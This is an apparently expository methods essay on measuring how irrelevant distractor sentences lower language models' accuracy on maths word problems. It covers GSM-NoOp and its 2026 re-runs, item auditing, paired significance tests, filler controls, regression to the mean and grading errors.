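The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the 25 models, all from 2024.

| Model | Without the statement | With the statement | Drop (points) |
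|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

The often-quoted fall of "up to 65%" matches the number of percentage points Phi-3-mini lost from its 83.7% score on the full GSM8K test. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) found a statistically significant decline on GSM-NoOp for every model. The smaller declines after changes to names and numbers are often statistically weak, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) also argues.

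Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. They suggested that training problems that mention a few unusual items often require subtraction, so the models subtract without considering what the statement means. They also saw models multiply whenever a problem mentioned a discount.

Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in the prompt to see whether examples would help. These were either variants of the same problem without the added statement, or different GSM-NoOp problems with solutions that ignored the added statement. Llama 3 8B did no better with either kind, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with the second. The researchers took this as a sign of a deeper fault that examples cannot fix. That conclusion is too broad, because some weaker models improved a lot with the first kind.

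"GSM-Symbolic" describes quality checks mainly for its templates. The researchers read ten random problems from each template and looked again at any problem that fewer than two models had solved. A problem with two defensible answers could easily pass that second check. The paper describes no separate check of the statements added in GSM-NoOp and gives no human scores. The researchers released the GSM-Symbolic dataset but not GSM-NoOp, so outsiders cannot count the ambiguous items in GSM-NoOp.

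### Three published items

The paper prints three items from GSM-NoOp along with wrong answers from the models.

| Question | Added statement | Accepted answer | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many kiwis does Oliver have? | Five were a bit small. | 190 | 185 |
| What should Liam pay now for school supplies? | Prices were 10% lower last year. | $291 | $261.90 |
| How much more do ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins? | The buyer plans to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins. | $60 | $39 |

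The answer about Liam is the hardest to defend. The problem gives current prices and asks what he should pay now, but o1-preview worked out last year's bill. The answer about the loaves is easier to defend because the donation comes in an "if" clause attached to the question, so a reader could think the question is about the food the buyer keeps. The answer about the kiwis falls in between. Small kiwis are still kiwis, but the sentence about their size has no obvious purpose unless it affects the count.

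### Why a reader might subtract the small kiwis

A sensible reader who follows Grice's maxim of relevance could assume that the writer mentioned the small kiwis because they shouldn't count, and so answer 185, just as such a reader could answer 14 for the bruised apples. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the models' answers with this argument.

School maths strengthens the assumption, because typical word problems contain no spare information. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* describes a problem in which Brian lives 17 km from school and Sylvia lives 8 km from it. When asked how far apart the two live, experienced pupils tend to subtract and answer 9 km because they have learned how such problems are usually meant to be solved, although Brian and Sylvia could live on opposite sides of the school.

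A tester can make an added sentence seem irrelevant by giving it no link to the story, but the sentence then looks out of place. *DIMSUM* (2025), a study of how the clauses of a maths problem relate to one another, cites a GSM-IC sentence about a brother's shoe size that is unconnected to the rest of the story and makes the text almost incoherent. Background detail fits better because it describes a person or object in the story, so the distractors that read most naturally are also the most likely to seem relevant.

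If a model subtracts the kiwis because it assumes they matter, it should stop once the prompt removes that assumption. ICLR Blogposts suggests telling models that some of the information may be irrelevant. Llama 3 8B got a similar cue from eight solved GSM-NoOp problems and did no better. This counts against the explanation that it goes wrong by assuming every detail matters, although a small model may fail to learn from examples that some details can be ignored.

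Rewording the question would be a cleaner test than adding a warning, since a warning could also prompt a model that relies on a shortcut to check its work. "How many kiwis of any size does Oliver have?" has only one reasonable answer and includes no instruction to look for irrelevant facts.

### The 2026 re-run

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not have access to GSM-NoOp, so they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the three published examples and had it add a distractor to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. This yielded 945 usable items.

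GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus then labelled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. The main analysis kept only the 117 distractors (12.4%) that GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant. This filter was much stricter than the one for NoisyBench, where Lee and colleagues discarded 2.7% of the items.

The post gives three examples of each outcome.

| Distractor | GPT-5.5's decision |
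|---|---|
| A shop gives 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors, and the order is smaller. | Kept |
| Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February, and the question is about a later period. | Kept |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls. | Kept |
| A review found that 3 of Qasim's baskets were worth two points, not three. | Rejected |
| The items were on sale for €12 each last month. | Rejected |
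| The same bags held 8 kg each last season. | Rejected |

Across all 945 items, the researchers found nearly the same drop as in the 2024 paper. On the 117 audited items, the drops were 0 to 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that the models had responded reasonably to facts that might matter.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested it. The re-run used the August 2024 version, which was current when the original paper came out. Its score fell by at most 2 points on the audited items, compared with 31.8 in the original experiment. Progress in AI since 2024 can't explain that difference, so it must come mainly from the choice of items. The post says that the original observations no longer describe the best models, but this result suggests that they may not have described GPT-4o fairly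 in 2024 either.

### Testing the re-run as hard as the original

With 117 items and accuracy near 95%, chance can move a score by about 4 points either way, and by more if many of the items come from the same templates. A two-point drop is two or three items. The re-run therefore can't rule out a real drop of a few points, but it does rule out one as large as GPT-4o's original drop, which would have meant about 37 extra errors.

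The auditors also disagreed about what to keep. Claude Opus accepted 36% of the distractors, about three times as many as GPT-5.5. The post gives their agreement as a kappa of 0.32. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.32 is low. But most of the disagreement may be about strictness. If the figure is for keep-or-reject decisions, two auditors with these acceptance rates would agree on 60.5% of items by chance. A kappa of 0.32 would then mean they agreed on about 73% of items, and Opus kept about 100 of the 117 that GPT-5.5 kept. Even if Opus had kept all 117, kappa would have been only 0.40.

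The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set of about 340 items that Opus 4.6 accepted, which makes the small sample less of a concern. But Opus 4.6 also wrote the distractors and was one of the models tested, so it was not an independent judge.

Selection is a more serious problem. The researchers excluded distractors that a reasonable solver might use in the calculation, but good distractors also fit that description. Suppose that all 945 distractors left the right answer unchanged but a third of them misled models. If the same third also misled GPT-5.5, it might label them ambiguous and reject them. Scores on the remaining items would then not drop, even though the models had made real mistakes on the rejected ones.

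The published examples suggest that GPT-5.5 may have rejected some added sentences that did not change the right answer. The sentence about Qasim's baskets does seem to change it, so GPT-5.5 was right to reject that one. But it also rejected sentences about last month's sale price and last season's bag size, although a careful reader would normally use the current price and bag size. Those sentences concern the past, just like the one about Luis's days off in February, which GPT-5.5 kept.

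The researchers argue that the similar drop on unaudited items shows that their distractors resembled Apple's. This is weak evidence, because a set with many broken items could produce the same drop as one with many fair but tempting items. Without seeing GSM-NoOp, nobody can tell what share of its items would pass an audit.

### A rebuilt set with tempting distractors

A second attempt to rebuild GSM-NoOp found large drops in scores. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three statements for each template. By hand, they chose one that left the calculation unchanged and was plausible enough to distract. They filled in the templates to make 5,000 items and checked a random subset for natural wording, an unchanged answer and a distractor that was not too easy to ignore.

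They also wrote two kinds of filler. One put the distractor's numbers in a neutral description, and the other had no numbers. The table shows the drop in points for three 2024 models that wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Filler without numbers | Filler with the same numbers | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

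Llama's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 78.0% with the distractors, and Gemma's fell from 85.9% to 55.6%. Extra text without numbers barely lowered accuracy, so length doesn't explain these losses. Adding a number in a neutral description lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points. The conversational explanation doesn't easily explain that part of the loss, because a neutral description gives the reader little reason to change the calculation.

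Most of the drop came from the distractors' content, but an ambiguous statement could lower scores as a tempting one would. Qu and Gomes checked only part of the set and don't report how independent readers interpreted it. They also chose statements that seemed likely to distract, whereas in the re-run GPT-5.5 did the opposite, removing statements that a solver might use. The two studies had no test models in common. Their results are therefore compatible, and neither measures the drop for a representative set of fair distractors.

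### How people do on similar items

None of the three studies of NoOp items reports how people answered them. This is a large gap, because the dispute is about what a reasonable reader would do.

The closest school experiment is *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, which tested 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6. In one problem, 684 contestants enter a cycling race, 248 drop out, and pupils must work out how many finish. The altered version adds that the contestants come from 10 countries. With such additions, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 45.0% on one-step problems and from 35.6% to 32.2% on two-step problems.

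Those differences were not statistically significant, but accuracy fell at least slightly in every grade on both types of problem, so a small effect seems more likely than none. Jia and Liang found a similar loss of 3.4 points among adults when they added a randomly chosen sentence to each passage in their reading test.

No sensible reader would subtract countries from cyclists, so the ten countries are more like the brother's pears than the small kiwis. The Dutch result therefore gives a human baseline for clearly irrelevant numbers but not for ambiguous statements. The pupils' schooling may also have helped, because maths teaching in the Netherlands uses many realistic situations and they may have seen more varied problems than pupils elsewhere.

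Other studies of people have mixed results. The review *Word problems* reports that people are less accurate when a problem includes extra information, and Shi and colleagues cite psychology experiments with similar findings. But *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) found that people reliably ignored irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task well. An irrelevant instruction may be easier to ignore than a detail about the things the problem asks the reader to count, so a tester needs human answers to the actual items.

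### An audit procedure

The first step is to have people solve the items without knowing the accepted answer or that anyone has added a sentence. Each person should see only one version of a problem, either the original or the altered one. The Dutch study came close to this by using different numbers and slightly different stories, and by putting related problems in separate booklets given about a week apart.

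Wrong answers from these solvers help separate hard items from ambiguous ones. Varied wrong answers to the kiwi item are probably arithmetic slips, but if a large share of people answer 185, the added sentence has changed how they read the question. The clean item shows how many errors to expect without that sentence.

The number of solvers also matters. Suppose the rule is to keep an item if at least four of five people give the original answer. An ambiguous item on which 60% of people would give that answer passes about a third of the time. Requiring nine out of ten reduces its chance of passing to about 5%, while a clear item that 95% of people solve would pass about 91% of the time.

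Independent judges who did not write the distractors and have not seen any model's answers should then read each item and decide whether a careful reader could defend a second answer. Asking them instead whether the item might mislead someone could encourage them to reject good distractors. A model can help find suspicious items, but people should make the final decision, especially when the test is meant to compare models with people.

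Qu and Gomes used a similar safeguard when classifying a model's errors. They disabled parts of the model and had two annotators label its errors without knowing which parts were off. They counted an error as a planning failure only when both annotators independently said it was one. The equivalent for an audit is to keep an item only if both judges find a single defensible answer.

Testers should set the threshold for agreement between judges before they run any models. A kappa of at least 0.6 on a trial batch is a reasonable choice. If the judges fall short, testers can clarify the instructions and try a new batch. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, and kappa can be low when judges differ only in strictness, so testers should also publish the raw agreement and the share of items that each judge kept.

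Researchers who add distractors should release the rejected items along with the judges' votes and the solvers' answers, and report the score drop for both kept and rejected items. They should measure each drop from the score on the same problems without distractors, since the kept problems may be easier to begin with. The human solvers' answers then help to explain any difference between the two drops.

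| Kept items | Rejected items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Models lose many points and people don't | Any result | The models make real errors |
| Models lose few or no points | Models and people both change their answers | The rejected items are ambiguous or wrong |
| Models lose few or no points | Models change their answers and people don't | The audit removed fair but tempting distractors |

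The re-run's results fit either of the last two rows. Having people solve a sample of the 828 items that GPT-5.5 rejected would show which row is right.

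## Measuring the drop

Once the items have passed an audit, the tester runs the same model on each one with and without the insertion. How much the drop means depends on three things the two scores don't show: how many items the model got right only without the insertion, how many it got right only with it, and how often its answers change when the same item is rerun unchanged.

### Comparing each item with itself

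Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 clean items right, and 144 after the tester adds a distractor to each. The score falls from 80% to 72%, a drop of 8 percentage points. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Fewer answers change | More answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 136 | 120 |
| Lost (right only on the clean item) | 24 | 40 |
| Gained (right only with the distractor) | 8 | 24 |
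| Wrong both times | 32 | 16 |
| Drop (points) | 8 | 8 |
| McNemar's statistic | 8 | 4 |

The last row comes from a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the items on which the model was right both times or wrong both times. If the distractors made no difference, each remaining item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. With b items lost and c gained, the statistic is

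(b − c)² / (b + c)

which gives 16² / 32 = 8 in the first case and 16² / 64 = 4 in the second. When an insertion has no effect, chance produces a value of at least 8 about 0.5% of the time and a value of at least 4 about 4.6% of the time. The usual cut-off is 5%, which corresponds to 3.84.

In the first case the model lost three items for each one it gained, which is hard to attribute to chance. The second case is borderline, and whether it passes depends on the version of the test. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. This lowers the two statistics to 7.0 and 3.5, so the second no longer passes. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) treat each changed answer as a coin toss and calculate the exact probability of so many losses. Their test is one-sided because they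 only want to know whether a model has got worse. The second case passes that test at about 3% but fails a two-sided version at about 6%. Testers should therefore choose a version before they see the results.

An interval is more informative than a pass or fail on a significance test. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 2.6 to 13.4 points in the first case and from 0.2 to 15.8 in the second. The best estimate is 8 points in both, so the second result is a less precise measurement, not evidence of a smaller effect. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as separate groups of items would get an interval of about −0.3 to 16.3 points in either case.

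The number of items needed to detect a drop also depends on how many results change. Kübler and colleagues show that when there is no real effect, the standard error of the drop is √(f/N), where f is the share of items whose result changes and N is the number of items. With 200 items and a true drop of 8 points, a two-sided test would detect the drop about 80% of the time if 16% of results change, but only about half the time if 32% do. Detecting a 3-point drop 80% of the time would take about 1,400 items even if only 16% of results change.

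Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. In ten runs with some randomness, Llama 3.1 8B got the same result every time on 5,604 of 12,032 questions. Their advice suits the small numerical errors they study, but it is risky for distractors, because the questions a model always solves may be the ones where a distractor visibly lowers accuracy.

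### Clean reruns and filler

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions with the same command. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so in theory the two runs should have been identical. Rounding errors still changed the result on 1.31% of the questions. Changing the hardware or software raised the share to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The overall score moved by at most 0.14 points, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

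A large number of changed answers doesn't by itself show that a model got worse. Two compressed versions of the model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of the results. The first version's score stayed level, while the second's fell by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain with so many questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance variation:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between runs

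The random error in a benchmark score has two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have been easier or harder for the model. The other arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only this second part, which Wang found is usually the larger one when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if they are compared without pairing. Pairing, which compares the models question by question, reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

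A tester could run every item ten times with the distractor and ten times without. A fall from nine successes to six on one item is stronger evidence of an effect than a single changed answer. But repeated runs can't replace a broad set of items, because even a hundred runs on 20 problems would give little evidence about any others.

A full test has at least four sets of answers: two from clean runs, one with filler and one with distractors. Each comparison between these sets isolates something different.

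| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| One clean run with another | How much scores vary by chance |
| Clean with filler | The effect of adding any text |
| Filler with distractor | The effect of what the distractor says |
| Clean with distractor | The total drop |

If the model in the example gets 156 items right with filler, then 2 of the 8 points come from adding text and 6 from the distractor's content. The tester should check those 6 points with a paired test comparing the filler and distractor results directly. A significant drop with distractors and a non-significant drop with filler don't by themselves show that the two drops differ.

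A clean rerun would also help explain the 24 gains in the second case above. Distractors seldom help a model solve a problem, so 24 gains suggest that its answers vary from run to run. If the model also lost about 24 items and gained about 24 in a clean rerun, the distractors would account for only about 16 of the 40 losses.

### How far harmless changes move a score

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. A judging model checked 2,400 samples of the four riskiest kinds of change and rated 99.8% as still containing the information needed to answer. The table shows the average number of points that four of the tested models lost under four of the changes. All four models now have successors. A minus sign means the score rose.

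| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 78.6 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 43.5 |
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| An added persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 14.8 |
| Different vocabulary | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | −2.7 |

The headline figure of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 21.6 points when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. Without filler for comparison, a distractor test on that model could show a large drop that irrelevant facts didn't cause. The persona and the quotation marks had very different effects, so filler should match the distractor in position, length and format. The typing errors are a harsher test than "harmless" implies, since every word had a 50% chance of containing one.

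Ten quite different changes, from spaces around punctuation to a persona to complete rewording, all left GPT-5's accuracy between 68.3% and 70.4%. But with spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at the ends of the prompt, it stayed within a point of its clean score. Ten separate effects of nearly the same size would be a strange coincidence, so something else may have differed between those ten runs and the clean one. Repeating the clean run would have helped to check this, but Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once.

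Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the wording of the prompt and how much from item difficulty. Wording accounts for about half in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. They ran each version only once, so these shares include random variation between runs, and they treat them as upper limits.

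A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. So if two models differ by a few points on altered items, a tester needs to know whether they would also differ with filler.

### Points, percentages and error rates

Two models can rank differently depending on whether the drop is measured in points or relative to the original score. One of the changes in Brittlebench deletes common short words such as "the".

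| | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 74.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy with words deleted (%) | 65.6 | 37.3 |
| Drop in points | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Relative drop in accuracy | 11.3% | 14.1% |
| Relative rise in errors | 32.0% | 10.9% |

GPT-5 lost more points, but Llama lost a larger share of its right answers. GPT-5's errors grew by a much larger proportion because it made fewer to begin with. All three measures are valid. The drop in points is the number of additional questions per 100 that the model gets wrong, while the relative drop is the share of its right answers that it lost. Readers can calculate all three measures if the tester publishes both the clean score and the altered score.

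Limits at the top and bottom of the scale distort every measure of the drop. A model that solves 3% of the clean items can lose at most 3 points, even if it fails every item once the distractor is added. Its relative drop would then be 100%, though that figure might be based on only two or three items. A model that solves every item easily may keep a perfect score even though the distractor makes its reasoning less reliable. A fall from 99% to 97% is small in points and in relative terms, but it triples the error rate.

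A model that knows nothing should score about 25% by guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options, so any distractor might lower its score only a little. A score well below 25% suggests another kind of failure, such as answers that the scoring program can't read. Llama 3.1 8B's 21.9% with quotation marks may be an example.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, show how much the measured rate of losses can depend on which scores are able to fall. They re-analysed SkillsBench, which tests coding agents with and without "skills", meaning folders of instructions and scripts for a task. The data covered 1,421 combinations of agent and task, with up to three runs in each condition. In 58% of the combinations, the agent failed every run without the skills, so adding them could not lower its score. Scores fell in 12% of all combinations but in 28% of those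 where a fall was possible. A stronger agent has more scores that can fall, so it may show more losses than a weaker one even if the skills do it no more harm.

A tester can limit these distortions by choosing items that the model solves often but not always. The runs used to choose the items must be separate from those used to measure the drop, because using the same results for both introduces another bias.

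### Scoring only the items solved before

The switch rate and XYEval's figures for previously solved tasks both include only items that the model got right without the insertion. Selecting items this way makes scores fall even when the insertion has no effect.

Suppose that a model solves 100 of 200 items 90% of the time and the other 100 only 50% of the time. On a first clean run it gets about 90 + 50 = 140 right. If the tester keeps those 140 and runs them again, still with nothing inserted, the model gets about

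90 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.5 = 81 + 25 = 106

of them right, or 76%. The score on the selected items has fallen by 24 points, from 100%, because some of the original successes were lucky. The model would also solve about 34 of the 60 items it missed the first time, so its score on the full set would stay at 70%. The selection hides those gains and keeps the losses.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Zhang and Long measured it in SkillsBench. They selected combinations in which the agent had scored at least 80% without skills. In the runs used for selection, adding skills seemed to lower the score by an average of 16.1 points. In held-back runs, the difference was 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. When they selected combinations that seemed to do worse with skills, the apparent loss of 56.2 points shrank to 9.9 in the held-back runs. That remainder was statistically significant,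 so not all of the loss was due to luck.

The remedy is to select items with one set of clean runs and measure the drop with new runs, both clean and altered. In the example, the tester would keep the 140 solved items, run them again without the distractor, and get about 106 right. If the model then gets 92 right with the distractor, the drop is 10 points. Comparing 92 with the original 140 would give a drop of 34 points. A new run with filler can replace the new clean run if the tester only wants to know how much the distractor's content adds to the drop.

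The bias grows if a model has to answer several versions of an item correctly. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presents each question in eight ways and reports "retention", the share of questions the model initially answered correctly that it gets right every time. The model in the example would retain 31% over eight identical clean runs. The study compares its eight models only on questions that all of them solved at first, and acknowledges that this does not make them equal in ability. Retention is useful for comparing kinds of presentation, but without clean reruns it can't show how much of the loss the presentations caused.

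### Many versions of the same problem

A tester can use templates to turn 100 problems into 5,000 items, but those items provide less information than 5,000 unrelated problems would. A model that can't solve a problem about compound discounts will probably fail most of the 50 versions of it. If all the versions of each problem always had the same result, the 5,000 items would provide no more information than the original 100 problems. An ordinary McNemar test assumes that items are independent, so it would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

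*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* takes account of this in a re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic. It compares the 100 original problems with versions that have new names and numbers. It leaves out GSM-NoOp, the distractor set, so its results don't concern distractors. But the same statistical problem affects any distractor set made from templates, including GSM-IC, which has hundreds of items for each of its 100 base problems.

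The researchers ran 20 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. One of them, Gemma 2 27B, gave the same result on every version of 56 of the 100 problems. For each model, they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives every template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + effect of being a new version + difficulty of the template

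They used bootstrapping to estimate how uncertain the middle term was. They drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, kept all the versions of each, and fitted the equation again. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the estimates. Drawing whole templates instead of single items keeps 50 versions of one problem from counting as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

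Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change, all declines. With 20 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about one significant result by chance. After correcting for this, only Phi-2's decline, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

These results weaken the claim that each model's decline is proven, but they don't show that there was no decline. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average across all 20. The basic Llama 3 8B fell 7.6 points and passed the test, while the version trained to follow instructions fell 7.1 and did not. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be a little easier than their new versions, most models' scores would fall together.

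The new versions were harder in one respect, because their numbers tended to be larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. To measure the load of numbers in a problem, the researchers who did the re-analysis added up the base-10 logarithms of its integers, so each extra digit counted for about one. When they included this measure in the equation, being a new version no longer had a significant effect in four of the eight models.

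Phi-2 was not among those four, but another test suggests that arithmetic was its main difficulty too. Its 20-point drop disappeared when the researchers asked it to write a short Python program and let the computer do the sums. It then scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions.

A distractor test can have the same fault if the tester changes the numbers while adding the distractor. The clean item and the altered item should come from the same filled-in template, with the same names and quantities. Both scores should also come from the tester's own runs. Phi-2's clean score was 60% in the re-analysis but 53% in the original study, so copying a clean score from a published table could create or hide a drop of several points.

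### Answers that nobody can score

An insertion can change how often a model gives a usable answer at all. Suppose that the 200 items had these results.

| | Clean | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 144 |
| Wrong | 36 | 34 |
| Cut off, unreadable or refused | 4 | 22 |
| Right, as a share of all items | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Right, as a share of usable answers | 81.6% | 80.9% |

The drop is 8 points over all the items but less than 1 point over the usable answers. Leaving out unusable answers can hide most of an insertion's effect, as it did when Gemini's formatted replies to AIME problems fell from 73 to 35. But counting them all as wrong can make a formatting problem look like a loss of mathematical ability. The best course is to base the main figure on all the items and report the unusable answers separately for each condition. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic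 Diagnosis* (2026) makes a similar split for formal specifications written by a model. Of 1,495 wrong outputs, 265 would not run, and the rest ran but had the wrong meaning.

Distractors often make replies longer, which can push more of them past a token or time limit. In the part of SkillsBench that recorded time-outs, agents ran out of time in 9.0% of runs with skills and 7.1% of runs without them. Discarding such runs removes more failures from the altered condition than from the clean one, so the altered condition looks better than it should. Rerunning the cut-off items with a higher limit shows how many the model could have finished.

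A model's reply often shows what went wrong. In the GSM-Symbolic re-analysis, Phi-2 was asked for the price of a six-hour car hire and kept doubling the hourly rate into a forty-sixth hour. Llama 3 8B's score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% when the researchers reworded the solved examples in the prompt, and many of its replies were empty. A related model calculated that −1 artists remained at a conference and replied that the question must contain an error, although the question was sound and the answer was 6. An inserted sentence could introduce a real error, so testers should read such replies before counting them as failures.

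Scoring programs also make mistakes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes one that ignored the requested answer line and took the last option mentioned in the reply. A model that gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong could lose the mark. This created a false difference of 29.8 points between two versions of a model. Distractors could cause the same error if they prompt a model to end with a remark about the irrelevant number. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a set of maths problems for one model because a mismatch in extracting its answers put even its baseline score near zero.

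Scoring may also explain some surprising results in Brittlebench. Qwen3 32B scored 65.1% on clean GSM8K problems and 20.5% with extra characters around the prompt. Even the clean score is low, given that a much smaller distilled Qwen model scored 89.5% in Pan and colleagues' tests. On programming problems, word-level changes such as typos and split words cut the same model's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models copied the changes into their code, which then would not run even when its logic was right.

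Testers sometimes use another language model to grade answers that a simple program can't, and that model's biases can affect the clean and altered conditions differently. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), superficial features that did not affect whether code worked lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge by up to 26.7 points. *LUCID* (2026) found that a model grading steps of reasoning was more biased on the later steps of a solution. Distractors tend to lengthen replies, so a bias of that kind could produce a drop in scores even if the answers were equally good.

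Testers need a grader's error rate for each condition, not just overall, because a difference between the two can distort the measured drop. Suppose a model answers 80% of the items correctly in both conditions, but the grader rejects 2% of its correct answers on clean items and 6% on items with distractors. The grader alone would create a drop of about 3 points. Testers can reduce this risk by showing the grader only the model's final answer and the accepted answer, without the inserted text. They should also have people check a sample of the grader's decisions from each condition.

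## Finding out how the model goes wrong

If distractors lower a model's score more than filler does, their content is causing some of the errors, but the drop doesn't show how. One model might add the brother's pears to Mara's apples. Another might leave out the pears but fail to subtract the apples she gave away. Both answers are wrong, but only the first model is following the every-number rule. Wrong answers are the easiest evidence to collect and are available from any model. Written reasoning and internal states can reveal more but are harder to interpret.

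### Errors that follow the distractor

The every-number rule leads to a particular wrong answer for each item, so a tester can write those answers down before running the model and then count how many errors match. Changing the distractor gives a stricter test, because an error that comes from the rule should change too.

| Inserted sentence | Answer from using every number | Answer from copying the inserted number |
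|---|---|---|
| Her brother picks 7 pears. | 25 | 7 |
| Her brother picks 12 pears. | 30 | 12 |
| Her brother eats 7 pears. | 11 | 7 |
| Her brother picks 5 pears. | 23 | 5 |

A model that answers 25, 30 and 11 to the first three versions is almost certainly including the pears in its calculation, and adding or subtracting them depending on the verb. Answers of 25, 17 and 18 would look more like ordinary slips. The last version is a poor test, because a solver who forgets the apples that Mara gives away also gets 23. Testers should choose numbers so that each suspected mistake gives a different answer, and check how often the predicted answer appears with filler.

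Jia and Liang had a strong case for a shortcut because nearly all the failures they examined took the answer from the inserted sentence. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) uses a looser measure for models that read images, checking whether a reply mentions the distractor. Wrong replies mentioned it much more often than right ones. A mention is weaker evidence than a matching answer, since a model may mention the distractor only to reject it.

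A matching error shows that the model used the inserted sentence, but it doesn't show that using it was a mistake. An answer of 185 kiwis could come from a careless subtraction or a sensible reading, so the item still needs an audit. Counting matching errors can also underestimate a distractor's effect, because a distractor can cause mistakes that don't involve its number, as the shampoo sentence in GSM-IC did.

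### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, wrote questions so easy that nearly every error must come from the distractors. Each question names two things, such as an apple and an orange, adds one to five distractors, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. In one set of 2,500 questions, the distractors are mathematical, such as statements of probability. In another set of 2,500, they are snippets of Python code.

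The team varied the length of the reasoning in two main ways. In the first, the prompt set a budget of up to 16,384 tokens and told the model to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, the team instead chose the low, medium or high setting. In the second, the model decided how long to reason. The team collected five replies to each question, ranked them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shortest and longest replies.

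The table shows how accuracy on the questions with mathematical distractors changed as reasoning grew longer. All nine models date from 2025 and now have successors.

| Model | Tester sets the length | Model chooses the length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Fell | Fell |
| o3-mini and o3 | Stayed near perfect | Stayed near perfect |
| o4-mini | Rose slightly with several distractors | Fell slightly with several distractors |
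| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose, then levelled off | Fell |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell sharply |

Claude Opus 4's score fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors, and to about 80% with code distractors. DeepSeek R1's score fell the most, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when R1 chose how long to reason. This doesn't show that long reasoning caused the errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the opposite explanation, in which a model that starts on a wrong path writes more because it struggles to recover. The two Qwen models fit this explanation well, since they did worse with longer reasoning only when they chose the length themselves.

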